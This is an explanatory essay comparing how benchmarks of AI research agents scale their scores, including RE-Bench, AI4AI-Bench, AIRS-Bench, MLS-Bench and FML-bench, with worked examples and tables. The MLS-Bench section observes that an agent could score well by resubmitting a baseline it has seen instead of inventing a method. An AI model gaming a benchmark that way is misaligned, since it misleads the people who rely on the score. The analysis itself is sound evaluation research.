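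An agent looks better when the expert it is compared with runs out of time. Suppose the baseline is 0.50, and an expert reaches 0.80 in eight hours but would reach 0.95 in a week. An agent that scores 0.80 has achieved 100% of the expert's eight-hour gain and 67% of the one-week gain. Both figures are correct, but the 100% means only that the agent matched one day of the expert's work.

An expert may also make no progress, which makes the formula divide by zero. Experts made no progress in 18% of RE-Bench attempts, even though, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, METR had chosen tasks on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. A benchmark maker who hired one expert per task and set the top of the scale at that expert's result could expect about one task in five to be unusable. METR avoided this by defining the scale with a separate reference solution and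 using the experts' attempts to interpret the scores.

Scores above 1 are possible because an expert's solution is not the best possible one. One agent in the 2024 tests wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. A score of 1.5 on a single task means the agent achieved one and a half times the reference solution's gain. In an average, though, very high scores can hide failures. An agent that scores 3 on one task and 0 on six others averages 0.43, the same as an agent that scores 0.43 on all seven. Capping scores at 1 would prevent this, but the benchmark could then not distinguish between agents that beat the reference.

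Another option is to set the top of the scale at the theoretical optimum. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 AI research tasks on which 0 is a working baseline and 100 is the best possible score, such as perfect accuracy or zero loss. On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% closes 71% of the gap. If the top of the scale were instead the best human solution, and that solved 80%, the same agent would close 91% of the gap.

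The best model on RSI Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7% in December 2026. This can't be compared with Fable 5's 81.7% on the speedrun, because some of the RSI Bench optima are unreachable and nobody knows what an expert would have scored on its tasks. The benchmark does handle noise and bad results carefully. It reruns every baseline to measure its average and spread, and it counts negative scores down to a limit of −100.

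### What matched conditions establish

RE-Bench's 71 attempts at only seven tasks took up to 568 hours of expert time. New tasks need new attempts, and an expert who has already solved a task can't attempt it fresh. Agents then caught up quickly, with Opus 4.6 passing in almost all runs about 15 months after the benchmark's release. Results from competitions and papers take much less effort to obtain, which is why MLRC-Bench and Epoch AI used them. But the people who produced those results did not work under the agents' limits.

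At an AI Engineer conference in 2025, Joel Becker of METR explained the expense by saying that human times are a useful scale for AI models only if humans and models do the same tasks under conditions that are as similar as possible. An agent may score below a Kaggle winner because the winner had more time or a better machine. Neither can explain a score below RE-Bench's experts, because METR gave agents and experts the same starting code, hardware and hours. RE-Bench's results also include the experts who made no progress, while a winning competition entry is the best of many.

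Matched conditions also allow a comparison at several time limits, which a final leaderboard can't provide. The 2024 agents scored higher than the experts at two hours and lower at 32, so they were faster but gained less from extra time. If METR had tested only one of these limits, it would have found either that agents were far better or that experts were.

Giving agents and experts the same number of hours doesn't make the comparison equal in every respect. An agent can write and test code much faster than a person, and an expert new to a codebase spends part of the eight hours learning what a colleague on the project would already know. Some of the tasks also suit agents because they can see their true score as they work. In 2025, METR found that a new model had "impressive AI R&D capabilities" on a subset of RE-Bench with this feature. An expert's advantage may be larger in research where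 the score is harder to check.

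## AI4AI-Bench and others: scales with several reference points

The share of the gap closed has no lower limit, so one very bad run can outweigh several good ones. Some benchmark makers avoid this by setting another reference point below the starter code. Chi and colleagues do so in AI4AI-Bench, released in August 2026, which tests whether agents can improve the algorithms that train AI models.

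### Ten research repositories

Each of the ten tasks provides a research repository with working code and one or more starting models. The agent has four hours on one graphics processor to rewrite the code. It can check a substitute for the final metric that takes less compute any number of times, but it can't check the final metric. On the eight tasks that involve training, the evaluators score the last three saved versions of the model and keep the best score. The other two tasks involve averaging existing models or pruning one (removing some of its weights), so the evaluators run the code once and score the result.

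The baseline is the repository's own code, rerun under the agent's conditions because published scores can come from different ones. Any advantage from keeping the best of three versions also cancels out, because the rerun baseline gets it too.

The comparison is less even on the pruning task. The original recipe removes about 70% of a language model's weights in a single pass, without any training, so it leaves most of the twelve hours unused. The rules allow agents to add training, and one submission that did had one of the best results.

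### The scoring function

The scale has three fixed points. With *u* for the score of an uninformative model, *b* for the baseline, *o* for the optimum and *s* for the agent's score:

- if *s* is no better than *b*: score = 0.1 × (*s* − *u*) / (*b* − *u*)
- if *s* is better than *b*: score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (*s* − *b*) / (*o* − *b*)

An uninformative model therefore scores 0, the original code 0.1 and a perfect result 1, with linear interpolation between adjacent points. A submission also scores 0 if it does worse than the uninformative model or produces no model.

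In one task, the agent has to train a model that judges which of two answers is better. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the original code reaches 74.9%. A submission that reached 77.1% scored 0.179, and one that reached 71.6% scored 0.087. Another reached 38.3%, which is worse than guessing, and scored 0.

| Task | Metric | Scores 0 | Scores 0.1 | Scores 1 | Best result (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
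| Write programs | Share solved | 0 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.138 (0.111) |
| Play Sokoban, a puzzle game | Share solved | 0 | 0.170 | 1 | 1.00 (1.000) |
| Judge pairs of answers | Accuracy | 50% | 74.9% | 100% | 77.1% (0.179) |
| Generate pictures | Aesthetic score | −12.76 | 5.84 | 23.23 | 17.7 (0.714) |
| Generate molecules | Negative log-likelihood | ∞ | 65.8 | 0 | 63.7 (0.129) |
| Prune a language model | Perplexity | ∞ | 53.4 | 1 | 13.0 (0.420) |

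Chi and colleagues define the uninformative point as the score of a model that knows nothing about the task. That is 0 for most solve rates and 50% for a choice between two answers. For the picture task, this point is −12.76, which looks more like the lowest possible value than such a model's score. It is so far below the baseline that even the worst result on that task, 4.49, scored 0.093.

The last two rows also have inconsistent uninformative points. For a likelihood, the written definition uses the uniform predictor, a model that assigns every option the same probability, but the published list of reference points uses infinity. The formula doesn't work with infinity because it would divide infinity by infinity. The published scores for results worse than the baseline fit a simpler rule, 0.1 times the baseline divided by the result. On the molecule task, for example, a result of 69.9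 scored 0.094.

### Why perplexity needs a logarithm

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 53.4 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 53.4 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

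One submission to the pruning task lowered the perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. On the raw numbers, this covers most of the distance to the optimum:

(53.4 − 16.2) / (53.4 − 1) = 71%

Chi and colleagues take logarithms first:

(ln 53.4 − ln 16.2) / (ln 53.4 − ln 1) = (3.98 − 2.79) / 3.98 = 30%

The logarithm turns perplexity back into the average of −ln *p*, which training normally minimises. The molecule task uses the same kind of quantity. Without the logarithm, the first improvements to a poor model look disproportionately large, as they do when a speed-up is measured in seconds saved. Halving a perplexity of 53.4 lowers the raw number by 26.7, while halving a perplexity of 2 lowers it by only 1.

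The submission scored 0.370 with the logarithm and would have scored 0.739 without it. Across all submissions, the average for the pruning task would have been 0.64 instead of 0.33. Removing the logarithm from this one task would have raised the mean for the whole ten-task benchmark from 0.166 to about 0.197.

### Results

Chi and colleagues tested six models at up to six levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations, with one attempt per task. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original code to the optimum.

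Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which means the agent made the repository worse. Nineteen of these produced no model. But more than half of the 124 scored at least 0.095, and many of these shortfalls are small enough that chance variation in training could explain them. In one attempt, the new code solved 43.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the original code solved 43.6%.

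An agent that changed nothing would score about 0.1 on every task. Four of the 29 configurations averaged less than that.

Most of the high scores come from two tasks, Sokoban and pruning. Without them, the mean falls to about 0.124. On Sokoban, the original code trains a model by trial and error and solves only 17% of the test puzzles. Five submissions solved all of them. The agents behind them generated puzzles, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to copy it. This was a good idea, but the original method had also left a lot of room for improvement. A weak baseline therefore still helps an agent on this scale, though less than under relative gain, where the same result would count as 488%.

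Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Submissions that changed how the model learns, for example its objective or its training data, averaged 0.226, while those that changed only things like training time or settings averaged 0.126. Stronger models made the first kind of change more often, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the change alone.

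### What depends on the 0.1

The original code's score of 0.1 is chosen rather than derived from the data, and it sets the penalty for failure relative to the reward for success. An agent can lose at most 0.1 by breaking a working program, but it can gain up to 0.9 by improving one.

Suppose agent A closes 5% of the remaining distance to the optimum on every task, while agent B closes 25% on half of the tasks and returns nothing on the others.

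| Score of the original code | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.313 |

The riskier agent B scores higher if the scale puts the original code at 0.1, but the steadier agent A scores much higher if the scale puts it at 0.5. A researcher who can discard a failed attempt and keep the original code may well prefer agent B, while a company that wants to install an agent's changes without checking them should prefer agent A.

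The choice would matter more if developers trained agents on these scores, a use Chi and colleagues have in mind. They wanted a score that changes everywhere along the scale, so that an agent can learn even from attempts that don't beat the baseline. With the original code at 0.1, training would also reward agents for taking risks.

### Optima that nobody can reach

As on RSI Bench, some of the optima are unreachable. On the molecule task, a score of 1 would require the model to assign a probability of 1 to every molecule in the test set, which is impossible because the probabilities of different molecules can't add up to more than 1. The best submission scored 0.129, and nobody knows what the highest achievable score is.

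On the pruning task, a perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every token of an encyclopedia text with certainty. The unpruned model's perplexity is a more realistic target. If that were 11, a submission that fully undid the damage from pruning would score 0.46, and the best result, 0.420, would be close to complete success.

The unlearning task, in which a model has to forget part of its training data, may be similar. Its optimum is 2.08, but the metric compares the result with a model that never saw that data. If a submission that matches this model gets a metric value of 1, as the comparison suggests, its score would be only 0.185. The best submissions scored 0.207.

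Low averages on AI4AI-Bench therefore don't show how far agents are from what a good researcher could do. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) sets the top of its scale at the best attainable result instead. This makes a high score possible, but somebody has to decide what is attainable and revise that estimate when an agent does better.

### AIRS-Bench: from the worst run to the published record

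*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses a published record as the upper reference point. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers. The agent gets a description and data but no baseline code, and has 24 hours on one graphics processor. Because there is no starter code to set the lower reference point, the benchmark uses the worst valid result that any tested agent produced.

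With *w* for that worst result, *r* for the record and *o* for the optimum, their formula amounts to:

score = log(|*w* − *o*| / |*s* − *o*|) / log(|*w* − *o*| / |*r* − *o*|)

The worst run scores 0 and the record scores 1. The scale uses the logarithm of the distance to the optimum. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore counts as much as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, because each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

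The researchers tested 14 agents at least ten times on each task and scored runs without a valid submission as zero. The average score was 0.241. Agents beat the record on four of the 20 tasks. A task counted as beaten if a single run exceeded the record, so the best of at least 140 runs was compared with one published number. Only 1.58% of all results exceeded the record.

### Old records and moving floors

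The four records that fell were not equally demanding:

- On Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the record of 85% dated from 2020. An agent reached 88% by fine-tuning a newer language model in the standard way.
- On a forecasting task about ride-sharing, the record belonged to a general forecasting model that its makers had not trained on that dataset. An agent reduced the error from 1.185 to 1.153 by training a small network on it.
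- The other two tasks concern pairs of sentences from a dataset called SICK. In one, the record of 90.5% came from fine-tuning a single language model. The agent combined two and reached 93.1%. In the other, an agent combined three models and raised a rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.89.

Lupidi and colleagues looked for better published results before settling on each record, but they could still have used an outdated one where researchers had stopped updating a leaderboard. *AI Research Preference Models*, whose experiments use the same 20 tasks, describes the records as those that stood when AIRS-Bench came out. As the field advances, a score of 1 therefore falls further behind the best current results.

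The floor can also move, because if a new agent produces a worse run than any before it, that run becomes the new zero and the other agents' scores rise. In *AI Research Preference Models*, an agent without the method under study averages 0.684, and two versions with it average 0.711 and 0.729. These are far above the 0.241 from February 2026, and the progress is probably real, but the exact difference is meaningful only if both calculations used the same worst runs. A fixed floor, such as the score of a constant prediction, would avoid this problem and be very easy to calculate.

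A bad floor inflates scores more without the logarithm. Suppose the worst run has an error of 100, the record is 0.1 and an agent has an error of 1, ten times the record. On a linear scale from the worst run to the record, the agent scores 0.99. With the logarithm it scores 0.67, because it has achieved two of the three tenfold reductions in error between the worst run and the record.

Lupidi and colleagues calculated the averages with and without the logarithm. For a task of predicting R2, a property of molecules, the average over all agents was 0.32 with the logarithm and 0.68 without it, which moved the task from fifth easiest to easiest. For a task of forecasting web traffic, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.37 without the logarithm.

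The logarithm fails at the optimum, where the remaining distance is zero and the score becomes infinite. The perfect Sokoban results in AI4AI-Bench would have received infinite scores under this rule.

### MLS-Bench: the strongest reproduced method at 0.5

*MLS-Bench* uses a scale that leaves room above the best known method. Each of its 140 tasks comes with at least three methods by human researchers, including the strongest that could be reproduced. If a method doesn't reach its published performance in the benchmark's code, the task is revised or rejected. The worst of these baselines scores 0 and the best scores 0.5.

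A curve connects the two points. For a metric with a limit, such as accuracy, let *f* be the worst baseline, *r* the best and *m* the limit:

score = ((*s* − *f*) / (*m* − *f*))^γ

The exponent γ is chosen so that *r* scores 0.5, and the limit always scores 1. If the best baseline lies halfway between the worst baseline and the limit, γ is 1 and the curve is a straight line. If the best baseline lies closer to the limit, γ is above 1, so early gains add less to the score than later gains of the same size.

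For a metric without a limit, the curve flattens instead. A result that beats the worst baseline by twice as much as the best baseline does scores 0.8, and one that beats it by three times as much scores 0.93. No result can reach 1, so a single very large gain can't dominate an average.

Most tasks have several metrics and several test settings. The benchmark averages the metrics within each setting and then takes the geometric mean over settings, so a zero in one setting makes the task's score zero. Combining scores also shifts the reference point. The best human method for each task averages 42.6 out of 100 across the benchmark, not 50, because the strongest method on one metric or setting may not be the strongest on another.

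In the main test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 36.0. It had seen the complete code of every baseline. If it had resubmitted the best baseline on each task, it would have averaged about 42.6, more than any of the five models tested. The agents are instructed to invent a new method, but the score can't show whether they did.

### FML-bench: the gain as a share of the metric's range

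*FML-bench* has 18 tasks, and its rule is the simplest of the four. With *b* for the baseline:

score = (*s* − *b*) / (best possible value − worst possible value)

The subtraction is reversed for metrics where lower is better, and negative scores become zero. For accuracy, the range is 1, so the score is the gain in percentage points. This avoids the inflated scores that relative gain produces when the baseline is close to zero.

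However, the highest possible score now depends on how much room for improvement the baseline leaves. In one task, a model gives favourable predictions to one group of people more often than to another, and the agent has to reduce this difference. The baseline difference is 0.173, so the highest possible score is also 0.173. Two of the six agents achieved it in every run by eliminating the difference.

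Three tasks have metrics with no worst possible value. For these, the benchmark uses the baseline as the worst value, which turns the score into the relative gain that the rule otherwise avoids. One is another unlearning task, in which a statistical test compares the model with one that was not trained on the data to be forgotten. A very small *p*-value means the two are easy to tell apart. The metric is −log₁₀ *p*, which is 166.8 for the baseline and 0 for perfect forgetting.

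The best average on this task was 0.968. This looks nearly perfect, but it corresponds to a *p*-value of about one in 200,000, so the test would still easily distinguish the two models. The baseline was so bad that an agent could remove almost all of the measured distance and still fail. (Here a logarithm is part of the problem. It makes the astronomically small baseline value usable, but it also gives credit for the long stretch between one hopeless *p*-value and another.)

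The unlearning task, one of 18, has a large effect on the averages. It supplies 41% of the total score of one agent, The AI Scientist v1. The two leading agents, The AI Scientist v2 and the much simpler Autoresearch, average 0.193 and 0.192. Without the three tasks that use relative gain, both average about 0.16.

The benchmark makers warn that the average mixes scales, and they also report how often each agent beats the others, which doesn't depend on the scale. But other researchers already use the average as evidence. For example, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of four tests of whether an agent that rewrites its own code has become better at research.

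### One result under every rule

Suppose a task is to classify items into two equally common classes. Chance accuracy is 0.50, the starter code reaches 0.52, the best known method reaches 0.95, and an agent reaches 0.60.

Some of the rules need further assumptions. For AIRS-Bench, these are that the worst run of any agent scores at chance level and that the best known method holds the published record. For MLS-Bench, they are that the starter code is the worst baseline and that the best known method is one the benchmark makers could reproduce.

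| Rule | Starter code (0.52) | Agent (0.60) | Best known method (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 0 | 0.154 | 0.827 |
| Share of the gap closed | 0 | 0.186 | 1 |
| AI4AI-Bench | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.906 |
| AIRS-Bench | 0.018 | 0.097 | 1 |
| *MLS-Bench* | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| *FML-bench* | 0 | 0.080 | 0.430 |

The agent passes the ten per cent rule with a relative gain of 15.4%. It scores highest on the AI4AI-Bench scale, at 0.25, but it would have received 0.1 just for returning the starter code. It earned the other 0.15 by covering a sixth of the distance from the starter code's 0.52 to a perfect 1.

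On AIRS-Bench, the record cuts the error rate from 50% to 5%, a tenfold reduction. The agent cuts it to 40%, which on a logarithmic scale is only 0.097 times the record's reduction.

On *MLS-Bench*, the agent's score is almost zero. The best known method is close to the limit, so γ is about 6.3 and the curve stays almost flat until the accuracy is high. An accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.03 and 0.90 would score 0.23. This curve suits a benchmark for inventing methods that beat the best existing ones, but it makes the score almost useless for comparing weak agents. If the best known method reached only 0.64, γ would be 0.5 and the same agent would score 0.41.

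The AIRS-Bench score also depends heavily on the assumed floor. If one buggy run had swapped the two labels and scored 0.10, then 0.10 would become the zero point, and the agent's score would rise from 0.097 to 0.281.

Within a single task, all of these rules rank valid results the same way, apart from ties at zero. Averaging scores over tasks can change the order. Suppose two tasks both have the reference points above. A steady agent reaches 0.80 on each, while an uneven one reaches 0.65 on the first and 0.93 on the second.

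| Rule | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | 0.625 | 0.606 |
| *FML-bench* | 0.280 | 0.270 |
| AIRS-Bench | 0.398 | 0.504 |
| *MLS-Bench* | 0.034 | 0.185 |

The steady agent has the higher average accuracy, 0.80 against 0.79, so it wins under the two rules that count equally every point of accuracy above the starter code. The other two rules give more weight to points near the top, where the uneven agent did well on one task. Which agent is better depends on whether the benchmark makers want reliable improvements or results close to the best known, and they have to decide that before choosing a curve.
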